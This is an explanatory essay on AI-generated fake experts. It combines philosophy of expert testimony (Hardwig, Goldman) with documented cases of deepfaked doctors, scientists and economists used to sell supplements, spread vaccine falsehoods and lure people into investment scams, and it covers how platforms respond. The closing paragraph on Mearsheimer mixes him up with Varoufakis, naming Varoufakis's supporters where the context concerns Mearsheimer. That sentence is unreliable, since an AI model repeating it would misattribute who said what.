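# AI-Made Fake Experts and Public Reliance on Scientific Testimony

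## Why people rely on experts they cannot check

An AI-made fake expert is a video, recording or online profile that makes a real doctor, scientist or economist appear to say things they never said, or presents an invented person as a specialist. In August 2025, for example, TikTok users could watch David Taylor-Robinson, a University of Liverpool professor who works on children's health, appear to recommend a probiotic for the menopause. He had not recommended it. *Revealed* (2025), an investigation by the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, reported that someone had altered footage of him speaking at a conference.

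A viewer of the video could not test its claim. She could not run a trial of the plant extracts in the product, and if somebody else had run one, she would probably have struggled to judge its quality. If she believed the claim, it was because a professor appeared to make it.

Scientific testimony is a claim that an audience accepts on the word of someone with relevant expertise, without checking the evidence. Everyone has to rely on it. For example, most people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have never read a study about it, but they are still right to believe it.

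### Why deferring is rational

It is less obvious than it seems why people are right to rely on experts they cannot check, because a long tradition in philosophy identifies rationality with thinking for oneself. Hardwig (1985) argued against that tradition in *Epistemic Dependence*. Suppose that person A has evidence for a claim and person B has none, but B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons for the claim, because A has done the necessary research. Hardwig argued that B then has good reasons to believe the claim too, even if B could never do the research, cannot judge the merits of A's evidence and does not understand it.

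Hardwig argues that people can rationally believe experts without having the evidence themselves, mainly because denying this leads to an absurd result. People in any complex society collectively know far more than one person could learn, so if rational belief required evidence of one's own, individuals would become less rational as their society learned more. Someone who insisted on checking everything would also end up with worse beliefs, because their inquiries would be crude and hasty. Scientists rely on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom could not have explained how the team arrived at a given number in it.

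Philosophers disagree about whether a person's reasons for trusting an expert count as evidence for the expert's claim. Hardwig thought they show only that the expert knows what he is talking about. His critics reply that this is indirect evidence for the claim. Either way, the person's reasons depend on the expert's, and the person may be relying on the expert through several other people. Hardwig said this chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who has the evidence, but a chain that leads to a fake expert may not.

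Hardwig knew that laypeople make mistakes when choosing experts. He wrote that by asking the right questions he might spot a few quacks and phonies, "but only the more obvious ones". He took some comfort in thinking that a layperson who picks the lesser of two experts still does better than one who relies on his own opinion. This reasoning depends on every candidate having done some research, and whoever scripted the menopause video may have done none.

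Hardwig's formula leaves out a step, presumably because it hardly needed stating in 1985. B must also have good reason to believe that A made the claim at all. A viewer who looks up Taylor-Robinson will correctly learn that he is a professor at a real university, but that won't tell her whether he said what the video shows him saying.

### How the fakes are made

A deepfake is video or audio made or altered with AI so that a real person appears to say or do something they did not. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) describes several types. The differences matter to viewers because each type leaves a different amount of the picture real.

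Lip-syncing software alters genuine footage by redrawing mainly the area around the mouth to match a new soundtrack, so the face, the lectern and the conference logo can all be authentic. The soundtrack often comes from voice cloning, in which a model learns a person's voice and then uses it to speak any text. Lyu, who researches deepfakes at the University at Buffalo, writes in *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake* (2025) that a few seconds of recorded speech are enough for a convincing clone, complete with pauses and breathing. Face swapping puts one person's face onto footage of another while keeping the pose, lighting and background. The related technique of reenactment keeps the person's own face but animates it with somebody else's expressions.

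Other systems need no footage. *TriDF* (2025), a benchmark for deepfake detection, includes presenters that software generates from an audio track, with synthetic lip movements, expressions and head movements. It also includes people generated from a written description alone.

Viewers used to be able to check for fakes by looking for flicker or for warping around the eyes and jaw. Lyu reports that newer video models no longer produce these flaws, and that their fakes now reliably fool untrained viewers on social media and in low-resolution video calls. Gazis and colleagues point out that making a fake also takes fewer resources than thoroughly authenticating a recording, so the work of detecting fakes falls mostly on the audience and on those who check recordings for it.

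Fake experts can be impersonated or invented. An impersonated expert is a real expert whose face, voice or name someone uses without consent, as happened to Taylor-Robinson. An invented expert is an AI-made person with no real counterpart whom someone presents as having professional credentials. Either kind can be used to give a false endorsement, in which the expert appears to recommend a product or an investment, or a false opinion, in which the expert appears to take a view on a matter of public debate. Because a false endorsement has to send viewers somewhere to spend money, it gives them a clue that they don't get from a false opinion, which is meant only to be believed.

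### What a layperson can go on

Hardwig had described the layperson's trust as blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought this too pessimistic. He took up Plato's question in the *Charmides* of whether anyone can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. He then asked how a novice might choose between two experts who disagree, assuming that she cannot use her own opinions about the subject. Without claiming to be complete, he listed five other kinds of evidence she might have: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, interests and biases, and track records. He was thinking of rival experts whose identity was not in doubt, so fake experts pose a different problem for his list.

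A novice can rarely judge an expert's arguments directly, because most of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether they are true. But she can watch experts debate, and if one keeps rebutting the other without being rebutted, that expert probably knows more. A fake video usually has no opponent in it, and if it has one, the same person can write both parts. A chatbot can draft the script for almost no money, and confident delivery costs just as little to produce. Goldman already considered quickness and smoothness weak signs of knowledge, since well-coached witnesses have them too.

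Agreement among experts looks more solid, but Goldman showed that numbers alone can be worthless. His argument uses probabilities. Suppose that expert X is three times as likely to believe a hypothesis H if it is true as if it is false. Learning that X believes H should then triple the novice's odds on H. When a second expert, Y, agrees, the novice should multiply the odds again by this ratio:

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

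If Y repeats whatever X says, both probabilities are 1, the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. The odds also stay the same if Y repeats X only some of the time, provided that he is as likely to do so when X is wrong as when X is right. Y's agreement adds evidence only if he might have noticed that X was wrong. Goldman had in mind a guru and his disciples, but the point applies equally to a set of videos by the same faker. Five fake professors recommending the same capsule provide no more evidence than one. A faker cannot easily produce agreement from real experts who looked into the matter separately and published their views in places the faker does not control.

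On Goldman's account, credentials are a record of other experts' approval, showing that a university or professional body has examined someone and found them competent. Anyone can caption an invented dermatologist "Dr", but getting her onto a medical register is harder, and a viewer who looks for her there will find nothing. When a fake impersonates a real expert, however, the credentials are real, and looking them up makes the fake more convincing.

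Information about an expert's interests is often easier for a novice to get. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. In a fake video, the professor looks impartial because he has no stake in the product, while the person who does is off screen. Viewers can at least notice that the advice ends in a link to a shop, but Full Fact could not establish whether the accounts behind such videos were earning commission on sales.

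Goldman thought that track records may be the novice's best evidence. In his example, only a specialist can predict now that a solar eclipse will occur over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether the prediction was right. A doctor similarly builds a record when patients recover, and people with proven expertise can then vouch for those they train. An invented expert can claim to have grateful patients, but a real record requires predictions or treatments that other people noted at the time, and faking those takes years or many accomplices. A fake that impersonates a real expert can use that expert's existing record.

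So independent agreement, credentials and track record are all fairly good protection against invented experts if the viewer checks them somewhere other than the video, but they offer very little protection against impersonation. The useful evidence in that case is whether the professor confirms the recording or whether it appears on a channel that he or his university controls, and none of Goldman's five kinds of evidence covers this.

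*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* accepts that laypeople have little hope of settling a technical disagreement themselves, but disputes that assessing the experts, even genuine ones, will reliably lead them to a better justified judgement. Goldman himself concluded that novices' prospects are mixed and their situation is "often daunting".

### Trust, reliance and discernment

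If fakes are hard to spot, people may believe experts less. Whether that would be a loss depends on which experts they stop believing, and several similar-sounding measures lead to different conclusions.

Trust is the expectation that a source is competent and honest, while reliance is believing or acting on what the source says. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), a paper on how people use AI systems that explain their output, treats trust as an attitude, which researchers can measure with questionnaires, and reliance as behaviour, which they have to observe. One measure of reliance is the "weight of advice", which is how far someone moves from their first estimate towards the adviser's, as a fraction of the gap between the two. A person who guesses 10, hears 20 from the adviser and settles on 15 has given the advice a weight of one half.

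*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) notes that a person may have little trust in a source and still have to rely on it. The review covers experiments on AI advice, but a patient with one doctor in town is in the same position. The review also distinguishes over-reliance (accepting incorrect advice) from under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). Calibrated reliance avoids both errors by relying on each source in proportion to how likely it is to be genuine and right, which are separate questions because a real professor can be wrong.

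Discernment is the gap between how much people believe genuine items and how much they believe fake ones. General scepticism means believing both less, with no gain in discernment. The invented figures below, on a scale from 0 to 100, describe two audiences that start out identical and then hear a lot about deepfakes.

| | Both audiences, before | Audience A, after | Audience B, after |
|---|---|---|---|
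| Stated trust in experts | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| Belief in genuine videos | 70 | 70 | 60 |
| Belief in fake videos | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| Average belief | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Discernment | 20 | 40 | 20 |

A survey of trust would show the same ten-point fall in both audiences, and so would a study that averaged belief over all the videos. But Audience A has learned to tell genuine videos from fakes, whereas Audience B has become warier of everything and believes real experts less than before. Discernment scores can also mislead, because an audience that believed genuine videos at 40 and fakes at 0 would also score 40 while doubting most of what real experts told it. How much harm this does depends on how common fakes are, a calculation for a later section.

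Research suggests that people can tell true news from false to some degree. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 research articles in which 194,438 participants in 40 countries rated the accuracy of true and false news. On average, they rated true items 1.12 standard deviations above false ones. They also erred towards doubt, and were somewhat better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news, by 0.32 standard deviations. The items were mostly headlines, some with pictures. Viewers may well do worse with deepfakes, which can appear to show a familiar professor speaking in his own voice.

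Warnings about misinformation can lower belief in true claims as well as false ones. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong either fact-checks, tips for spotting misinformation, news coverage of the problem or, in a control group, none of these. Most of the interventions lowered belief in both true and false claims in the United States and Poland, but the effects in Hong Kong were not statistically significant. People's general trust mostly stayed the same, so a survey that measured only trust would have missed the change. The effects did not last, at least in the United States, where they had disappeared a week later.

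## Fake videos of real doctors and scientists

David Taylor-Robinson, the Liverpool professor in the menopause video, does not have a TikTok account. He learned about the video on 11 August 2025, when a colleague emailed to ask whether he knew he was appearing on TikTok. His case is unusually well documented because Full Fact traced both the footage used to make the fake and the shop the video sent people to.

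### The "thermometer leg" video

The genuine footage shows Taylor-Robinson at a Public Health England conference, talking about the health divide between north and south. In the altered version he talks about "thermometer leg", supposedly a symptom of the menopause in which women who get too hot at night stick one leg out from under the blanket. He then recommends a probiotic from Wellness Nest, a US supplements company. The scriptwriter also invented a track record for him, having him say that women he works with often sleep better within weeks.

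The same account, @better_healthy_life, posted other fakes of Taylor-Robinson that used footage of his appearance before a parliamentary committee in May. It also posted eight fakes of Duncan Selbie, the former chief executive of Public Health England. These seem to use footage from a talk at the same conference. Selbie told Full Fact that the video it sent him was "an amazing imitation", but its content was "total nonsense".

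A cruder video on the account appears to show Natalia Zubarevich, a Russian economist, talking about the menopause in a mixture of American and British accents. Neither she nor Taylor-Robinson is an expert on the subject. The faker seems to have wanted people who look and sound like authorities, whatever their field. Zubarevich's field is a clue that the video is fake, but viewers would have to look her up and then decide that her field mattered.

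Advertisers do not need AI to present a scientist as an expert in another field. Katalin Karikó, a biochemist and pioneer of the mRNA technology behind some Covid vaccines, complained that advertisements for antifungal products used her name and picture and called her an expert in dermatology, according to Hungary Today. AI now also lets advertisers make the expert appear to deliver the sales pitch personally.

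The university's communications team reported the Taylor-Robinson videos to TikTok, which replied that it had found no violations. Taylor-Robinson and his children then reported them too. A couple of days later, TikTok told the family that the videos did break its rules. It said it would stop recommending them, but it left them up. The Health Foundation, which funds Full Fact's health fact-checking, contacted Full Fact on his behalf. TikTok removed the videos and permanently banned the account only after Full Fact emailed it on 24 September, and it blamed a moderating error for the delay.

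### How many people believed it

By the time of the ban, the thermometer leg video had more than 365,000 views, 7,691 likes, 459 comments and 2,878 bookmarks. These figures don't measure how many people it deceived, since a view may come from someone who scrolled past after a moment or watched twice, and people also share videos to laugh at them. The comments are more informative. One viewer, who wrote "It sounds good to try these but expensive", had apparently taken the recommendation seriously. Another wrote "OMG that's so me", which refers to sleeping with one leg out and doesn't show whether the viewer believed the video.

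Sales would be a better measure. The video brought in about 365 orders if one view in 1,000 led to a purchase, but only three or four if one in 100,000 did. The public figures fit either rate. Full Fact asked Wellness Nest whether the links on accounts that posted deepfakes had generated any sales, and the company did not answer.

The number of fakes is a poor measure of how many people see them. Apotheke Adhoc's *Hirschhausen und Abnehmmittel*, an article from a German pharmacy news service, reports more than 2,000 fakes of the doctor and television journalist Eckart von Hirschhausen, but one popular video could reach more people than all the others together. John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, says in Axios' *Doctors' growing AI deepfakes problem* that doctor deepfakes are probably underreported because people find them embarrassing.

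Some anecdotal evidence suggests that the fakes can fool people who know the expert. Sanjay Gupta, CNN's medical correspondent, has appeared in fake advertisements for products such as a supposed breakthrough cure for Alzheimer's disease. He said that some of his acquaintances had believed the fakes, and that the quality of the latest ones was "really quite stunning". A friend told Taylor-Robinson that the friend's wife had nearly fallen for the menopause video, until the couple's daughter said it was obviously fake. Nobody knows how many acquaintances saw through the videos and never mentioned it, but these anecdotes suggest that knowing someone's real face and voice is not much protection. The daughter presumably knew Taylor-Robinson no better than her mother did, and was quicker to suspect AI.

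### Who gets paid

Wellness Nest uses affiliate marketing, in which a company pays outsiders to bring in customers. Each affiliate posts a link to the company's shop. The link usually contains a code, so the company knows whom to pay when a customer buys something through the link.

This gives affiliates a reason to use fake experts. They need no stock and never deal with customers, and if a platform bans their account, they can open another. A deepfake costs little to make, so a handful of sales may cover the cost. The seller gets the sales and can truthfully say it didn't make the videos.

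Full Fact found that many of the accounts posting deepfakes linked to the Wellness Nest website, and that some of the links contained what looked like referral codes. It could not confirm that the accounts belonged to the company's affiliate programme, and Wellness Nest said they were "100% unaffiliated". The company had responded somewhat differently in July 2025, after the French newspaper *20 Minutes* reported on similar fakes of well-known French people. It wrote then that some affiliates' promotions "go too far", that its rules forbid misleading claims, and that a small team could not monitor affiliates around the world.

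The codes could probably settle the matter, because if they are affiliate codes, Wellness Nest or a firm that manages its affiliates should have a record of who is paid for each one. Full Fact asked the company whether it had ended any agreements over deepfakes and got no answer. Full Fact also found a blog that purports to teach readers how to earn money from Wellness Nest by making deepfake videos. The blog is evidence that somebody saw commission as a reason to make these fakes, but it doesn't show that the people behind @better_healthy_life had read it or were earning anything.

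Commission would also explain the odd choice of experts. Someone paid per sale has no reason to prefer a menopause specialist to a children's doctor if both sell equally well, and may care more about good footage. Full Fact describes doctors who have appeared on popular health podcasts as obvious targets. Michael Eisenberg, a urologist at Stanford, and Aditi Nerurkar, a stress specialist at Harvard, confirmed that TikTok videos of them were fake. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, identified the orthopaedic surgeons Paul Zalzal and Brad Weening in similar videos. The surgeons, who host their own podcast, warned their followers in January 2026. The accounts mostly did not label the videos as AI-made, although TikTok requires such labels.

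In a 2024 AFP report carried by NDTV, the AI expert Henry Ajder said that doctor deepfakes had taken off that year and typically targeted older audiences by imitating doctors from daytime television. Fakers have since imitated Michael Mosley, a British doctor and broadcaster who died in 2024. The radio station LBC found deepfakes of him with links to Wellness Nest products. Unlike a living doctor, he cannot deny having made the recordings. Some fakers who need only a convincing manner have moved on to inventing doctors.

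Some fakes do not fit the affiliate model. In May 2026 a Facebook advertisement appeared to show Divya Perumal, an ophthalmologist in Auckland, promoting a medicine that could restore eyesight. Perumal told Jones (2026), in *Auckland ophthalmologist victim of deepfake video*, that she is not certain the product exists. When banks blocked patients' payments, the sellers told the patients that the item was reserved for them, urged them to buy it within a limited time and asked for their card details. Sellers who do this may want the card details more than payment for the medicine.

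In Taiwan, by contrast, the products arrive. *Doctors Impersonated, Patients Misled*, Wei-Ting Chen's investigation for the Taiwan FactCheck Center, examined three websites that used the name of Da-Wen Lu, a glaucoma specialist, to sell the same products. The operators had registered all three addresses for only one year and hidden their identities. Two of the registrations listed Chinese provinces and the third listed Arizona. Lu suspects a highly organised operation, because the same product keeps appearing on different sites with different videos of him.

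### Scientists and false opinions

Fake videos also show scientists making claims about vaccines, medicine and space. In a video that circulated in June 2025, the South African news anchor Oliver Dickson appears to interview Salim Abdool Karim, an epidemiologist who directs the AIDS research centre CAPRISA. Abdool Karim appears to say that Covid vaccines are harming and killing people. He rejected the whole video in a CAPRISA statement, according to *CAPRISA condemns fake COVID-19 vaccine video* (2025), a report by the South African government news agency SAnews. According to a fact-check on allAfrica, Dickson also called the video fake, and the country's Department of Health thought its makers wanted to spread anti-vaccine messages.

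Christian Drosten, a German virologist, gave an interview to the Austrian news programme *ZiB 2* on 26 February 2025. Somebody altered the footage so that he seems to attack Covid vaccination and urge viewers to clean their blood vessels. VOL.AT's *APA Fact Check on Fake "ZiB" Interview with Christian Drosten* reports that both the presenter, Armin Wolf, and Drosten's hospital, the Charité in Berlin, confirmed that the video was fake. A viewer who vaguely remembered the real interview would have been more likely to believe the altered version.

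False opinions and false endorsements can also appear in the same video. One fake shows Theresa Tam, Canada's chief public health officer during the pandemic, making false claims about Covid vaccines. It was made to sell a product, according to AAP FactCheck's *Deepfake video spouting COVID vaccine lies is a product plug*. The genuine interview has a well-known CBC presenter and the network's logo, whereas the fake has an unnamed presenter, no logo and a news ticker partly in Italian.

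Like the fake doctor who attacks vaccines, others attack mainstream medicine to sell a product. The fake Perumal accuses a cartel of medical professionals of hiding a cheap cure. InSight+, a publication of the *Medical Journal of Australia*, describes a fake video in which the diabetes specialist Jonathan Shaw appears to say that metformin, a standard drug for type 2 diabetes, is not enough, and to call doctors who still prescribe it "idiots". The video promoted a product that Australia's medicines regulator had not approved.

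Attacks like these make sense as a way to sell supplements. A patient whose diabetes is under control with metformin has little reason to buy one, so the seller first has to persuade her that metformin is failing. She may also ask her own doctor about the product, and an attack that seems to come from another doctor she trusts gives her a reason to ignore the answer.

The fakes of physicists are different because they may not advertise a product. In the autumn of 2025, people speculated wildly about 3I/ATLAS, a comet from outside the solar system. In one fake, the physicist Michio Kaku appears to confirm that the comet came from another galaxy and that NASA had classified its true origin. IBTimes UK's *Is AI the Real Threat?* reproduces a public post from 28 October in which Kaku complained about "crazy false claims that are not my own". The footage came from an interview that did not mention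 aliens or government secrecy. The British physicist Brian Cox reported similar fakes of himself.

A YouTube channel called "Dr. Avi Loeb" cloned the face and voice of the Harvard astronomer of that name. Loeb confirmed to Futurism by email that the videos were fake (*Fauxvi Loeb*). Loeb has argued that the comet 3I/ATLAS could be an alien spacecraft, so viewers who knew his work well would have had less reason to be suspicious. Someone who knows Kaku's views, by contrast, might doubt a video of him discussing a NASA cover-up. Futurism suggests that public interest in the comet made the topic lucrative. The money may have come from audience size rather than sales.

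The American astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson tried to warn people about fake videos by making one of himself. In the video, he appears to conclude that the Earth might be flat, before the real Tyson reveals the trick. Daily Dot reports that he also said friends had fallen for fake science videos of him. One of them, the actor Terry Crews, texted Tyson about a video that had impressed him. That video was about the Big Bang, according to the page for *Deepfakes and the War on Truth with Bogdan Botezatu*, an episode of Tyson's own programme, StarTalk. Most of Tyson's audience would be suspicious if he endorsed a flat Earth but would expect him to talk about the Big Bang.

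### Getting a fake removed

Taylor-Robinson was able to report the videos, but Perumal could not report the advertisement to Meta, which owns Facebook. She found out about it when a member of the public sent her a link. She calls it a dark ad, meaning that Facebook showed it only to selected users and it did not appear on public pages or in searches, so she had little chance of finding it herself. Meta's form for reporting scams required a Facebook address, and the advertisement had none that she could give.

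In *Deepfake eye scam a 'public safety risk'*, the journalist McRoberts reports that Perumal also went to the police, the online safety organisation Netsafe, Google's service for flagging dangerous websites, the company hosting the site, and two professional bodies. McRoberts had a personal interest in the story because the same advertisement contained a fake of him. Perumal told Jones that Meta's tools suit ordinary copyright complaints, and that doctors need a separate way to report people who steal their identities.

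Other platforms have responded unevenly. When Full Fact showed Google a YouTube account that had posted many apparent deepfakes, Google labelled the videos as altered or synthetic. Meta told Full Fact that it removes harmful misinformation, but Full Fact could see no action against the accounts it had reported. X had not replied by publication. YouTube eventually removed the fake Loeb channel, according to IBTimes UK's *YouTube Takes Down AI-Generated 3I/ATLAS Channel To Fight Misinformation*.

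Removed videos often reappear. Hilary Jones, a British television doctor, hired an investigator to track fakes of himself and complained that they "just pop up the next day under a different name". Jin-Shing Chen, chief of surgery at National Taiwan University Hospital, estimates that scammers have used his identity in more than a dozen campaigns. In Quebec, the emergency physician Alain Vadeboncoeur learned of four fakes of himself in one week, CBC News reported in *Quebec physicians warn of deepfake scams using their likeness to sell medications*. As of September 2026, Canadian doctors still had no clear way to get such videos removed, according to Pelley (2026) in *Deepfake doctors peddling bogus cures are becoming more convincing*. Michel Cymes, a French television doctor, said in 2024 that he was taking legal action against Meta. The American Medical Association has asked lawmakers to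 make platforms act faster.

Hospitals have started to deal with the problem themselves. In August 2026 the Belgian university hospital UZ Gent warned the public about videos in which medical professionals seem to recommend supplements and medicines. Newsmonkey's *UZ Gent waarschuwt voor AI-deepfakes* (2026) reports that one of the victims, Professor Piet Hoebeke, had gone to the police. The hospital said that none of its staff had made or approved the videos, and asked people to forward suspicious advertisements to a national reporting address. It was the third major Belgian case in six months, after fakes of Marc Van Ranst and Geert Meyfroidt of UZ Leuven. In *Increase in deepfakes also affects healthcare providers*, the Dutch university hospital Radboudumc says that it cannot catch every fake on its own, and it gives the public a form for reporting them.

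All of this depends on somebody noticing each fake. Two hospitals in Taiwan offer a simpler defence. Staff on the main phone line at Taipei Veterans General Hospital tell callers that its doctors "do not sell medicine online". Jin-Shing Chen has put up a large notice outside his clinic that reads "I do not sell medicine." A patient who knows this can dismiss any video of him selling lozenges, however realistic, even if nobody has reported it. Perumal made a similar point about New Zealand, where doctors may not advertise or endorse drugs in the way the video suggested. But a rule like this works only against false endorsements. It would not have helped anyone who watched the fake of Abdool Karim, because epidemiologists do give interviews about vaccines.

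### Who is harmed

Denmark has one of the clearest documented cases of harm to patients. A fake advertisement shows Søren Brostrøm, who became famous as head of the national health authority during the pandemic, praising a medicine on the sofa of a morning television programme. Two men in their eighties bought it because they thought he had recommended it, and medication errors followed, according to B.T.'s *Falske reklamer med Søren Brostrøm har ført til fejlmedicinering* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the newspaper *Politiken*. *Politiken* spoke to both men. A doctor who treats one of them said it was "impossible" to explain to him what a scam or deepfake is, so a public correction would probably not have helped him.

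In New Zealand, an elderly woman with end-stage glaucoma tried to buy the medicine in the Perumal video, but her bank declined the payment. She then contacted Perumal's clinic to ask for it. As of June 2026, Perumal knew of no patient who had managed to use the product. The banks stopped these purchases by recognising suspicious payments, so they didn't have to judge whether the video was real.

Some patients in Taiwan spend considerable sums on the products and then get an appointment with the doctor in the video, who tells them that he never recommended anything. Lu and Jin-Shing Chen say many of the products look fairly harmless. Some of the eye drops may be little more than saline solution, and pills for lung disease are often starch with flavouring. But the ingredient lists are incomplete, so neither doctor can be sure what patients are taking.

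The greater fear is that patients will give up treatment that works. Sean Mackey, a Stanford professor of anaesthesiology whom fakers also imitated, warned Full Fact about this, and Perumal worries about it for people with glaucoma, who can go blind without treatment. Jin-Shing Chen says some people with cancer or chronic illnesses already delay proper care because of the advertisements. He is in a position to know, but Wei-Ting Chen's report does not describe an individual case. The fake video of Shaw could lead people to stop treatment because it disparages metformin, which many of its viewers were probably taking. InSight+ reports that the video confused people with diabetes, but this does not show that anyone stopped taking the drug.

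The impersonated doctors are victims too. Perumal called the experience "deeply violating", and she and others have had to spend time on police reports, press statements and worried patients. Doctors and researchers have begun to describe such experiences in medical journals, as in *Artificial intelligence-generated deepfakes in healthcare and biomedical research* (2025). Whyte warns that patients could also sue a doctor over product recommendations or advice that the doctor never gave, but Axios gives no example of such a lawsuit.

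Many of these doctors worry most about trust. François Marquis, another Quebec physician whose face fakers have used, pointed out that the fakes put at risk anyone who trusts physicians, not only his own patients. Wei-Ming Chen, the superintendent of Taipei Veterans General Hospital, fears that viewers who believe the fakes will conclude that doctors have become unreliable. Viewers who recognise the fakes may also become warier. Sir Jim Mann, a New Zealand diabetes specialist, told RNZ (2025) that after a fake of him circulated, several people called it a good lesson not to believe something just because someone well known says it. That lesson might protect them from the next fake but also make them less inclined to listen to Mann.

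## Fake videos of economists and political scholars

Scammers who want viewers' savings make fake videos of well-known economists offering stock tips. Other fake videos show scholars commenting on the news. Viewers have much less reason to be suspicious of these, because the scholars also comment on the news in real life.

### Stock tips from famous economists

A fake Instagram video shows the economist Gary Stevenson at a desk at home. In it, he appears to claim that one of his tips made somebody $100,000 in ten days, and he invites viewers to join his WhatsApp group. *The deepfake hustle*, an article on the Israeli business news site CTech, describes similar fakes of Abby Joseph Cohen, a Columbia Business School professor who used to work at Goldman Sachs, and David Kostin, a Goldman strategist. Scammers have also impersonated the fund manager Anthony Bolton and the business professor Scott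 Galloway.

Kostin and Bolton appear to discuss a subject they know well, unlike Natalia Zubarevich on the menopause. The offer is suspicious because people like them do not usually give stock tips to strangers on a messaging app.

On 11 March 2025, a former colleague of Martin Wolf, the economics commentator of the *Financial Times*, saw a fake of him on Instagram. It invited people to join an investment group that he supposedly led. The newspaper got Meta to take the advertisements down, but more appeared. A colleague then searched Meta's public library of advertisements and found at least three deepfake videos and several doctored images, which ten fake accounts had used in more than 1,700 slightly different advertisements. These reached over 970,000 users in the EU, according to Wolf's own account in The Irish Times, *Playing ‘whack-a-mole’ with Meta over my fraudulent avatars* (2025).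 The total must be higher, because the advertisements were in English and Meta has to publish such figures only for the EU. Like the TikTok views, these figures don't measure how many people believed the fake Wolf.

Wolf says he never gives investment advice. Like the surgeon's notice in Taiwan, this statement lets anyone who knows about it dismiss all 1,700 advertisements. A similar statement would be less useful to Kostin, whose work involves giving views on the stock market.

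### How the schemes take people's money

The video only has to get people into the chat group. Some groups then run a "ramp-and-dump" scheme, which the FBI describes in *Fraudsters Target US Stock Investors through Investment Clubs Accessed on Social Media* (2025). The organisers secretly build up a large holding in a cheap stock and spend weeks or months encouraging members to buy it. These purchases push up the price, then the organisers sell and the price collapses.

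Suppose the organisers buy a million shares at 50 cents and the members' purchases push the price to $4. If the organisers sell at an average of $3, they make $2.5 million. The members, some of whom paid nearly $4, are left with shares that may soon be worth 50 cents again.

The scheme also gives the fake expert a track record, the kind of evidence that Goldman rated most highly. The stock goes up after the expert recommends it, because the victims are buying it. A cautious member who watches for a few weeks before investing will see the tips come true. She may also see other members celebrating, although the FBI warns that some of them may be bots or fake accounts.

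Other groups send their members to a fake trading platform. The US markets regulator, the SEC (2025), has charged three supposed cryptocurrency platforms and four WhatsApp investment clubs with taking at least $14 million from American investors. It alleges that the clubs won people's trust with tips that supposedly came from AI, then persuaded them to deposit money on the platforms, where no trading took place. When investors tried to withdraw their money, the platforms allegedly demanded fees in advance, which some victims paid.

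Deepfakes of well-known financial professionals helped to recruit these investors. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the deepfakes appeared in many of the clubs' advertisements, while Finance Magnates, which covers the trading industry, says they appeared in some. The Record also reports that fake professors posted commentary on the economy in the chats. Someone who joined because of a deepfake therefore then heard from other supposed experts for weeks, which makes it hard to tell how much of the $14 million the deepfakes brought in.

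Scammers can also simply ask for payment. Micha Catran, an Israeli who makes videos about finance, told CTech that strangers write to ask when they will get the course they think they paid him for. One of them thought he had sent Catran 30,000 shekels.

Complaints to the FBI about ramp-and-dump fraud were at least 300% higher in 2025, as of July, than in 2024. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, has seen a sharp rise in complaints about fraudulent investment groups since the autumn of 2023. Neither body separates cases with deepfakes from those without, and scammers can impersonate an analyst using only a name and a photograph. The fakes were still circulating in 2026. The OECD's *AI Deepfake Scams Target Investors on Meta Platforms* (2026) records public warnings about them from authorities in North Carolina and Hawaii.

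### What Meta earns from scam advertising

Meta made money from the fakes of Wolf because the scammers paid to run them as advertisements. Internal documents reviewed by Reuters (2025) show that in late 2024 Meta projected that about 10% of its revenue for the year, or $16 billion, would come from advertising for scams and banned goods. Its staff estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements, those with clear signs of fraud, every day. Meta earned about $7 billion a year from these.

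Fake economists account for an unknown share of this money. The $16 billion also includes illegal casinos, fraudulent shops and banned medical products, many of which can be advertised without a deepfake. But the figures suggest Meta would lose a lot of revenue if it removed every suspicious advertiser.

Wolf (2025), in *We have to be able to hold tech platforms accountable for fraud*, cites another Reuters finding, that Meta bans an advertiser only if its systems are at least 95% certain the advertiser is committing fraud. If they are less certain, Meta charges the advertiser more. So a company that Meta thinks is 90% likely to be a fraud can keep advertising at a higher price. This may deter some scammers, but Meta earns more from those who pay. A Meta spokesman told Reuters that the documents gave "a selective view" and that Meta fights scams aggressively.

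Meta eventually enrolled Wolf in a system that uses facial recognition to find such advertisements. By November 2025 the fakes had disappeared, and he concluded that Meta can stop them when it wants to. His experience is good evidence that the system can protect one well-known person whose newspaper has complained repeatedly. It is weaker evidence that Meta could protect everyone, since the scammers may have switched to people who were not enrolled.

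Catran got less help when he reported fakes of himself. Meta replied that they did not break its rules, whereas X removed every account he reported within 24 hours. He now regularly posts warnings to his followers, and says that some unfollow him because they don't want the risk. If he is right about their reasons, he has lost real followers because of the fakes, including people who knew about them.

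### Opinions that a scholar might really hold

In *I'm watching myself on YouTube saying things I would never say*, the economist and former Greek finance minister Yanis Varoufakis (2026) describes how a colleague congratulated him on a video talk about geopolitics. When he watched it, he could not remember recording it and started to worry about his memory. He found nothing wrong with what he was saying. After a couple of minutes, he noticed that the video showed him at his desk in Athens, wearing a blue shirt that had never left his island home.

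If Varoufakis could not tell from the opinions that the video was fake, his viewers had little chance of doing so. Such a video has no sales pitch to alert them, and its opinions may be close to what the person really thinks. Varoufakis writes that the fakes say things he might have said, "sometimes intermingled with things I would never say". Regular readers of his work will recognise the first kind, which may make them more willing to accept the second. Even a video that gets his general views right can mislead people into believing invented facts on his authority.

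The political scientist John Mearsheimer (2026), in *John Mearsheimer on His Fake AI Problem*, writes that some fakes of him fool even people who know him well. Supporters of the economist Yanis Varoufakis send him videos and ask whether he really said those things. His opponents share them as proof that he is an idiot, and have little reason to check because the videos confirm what they already thought of him. Varoufakis has also wondered whether the fakes might lead audiences to judge arguments instead of speakers.

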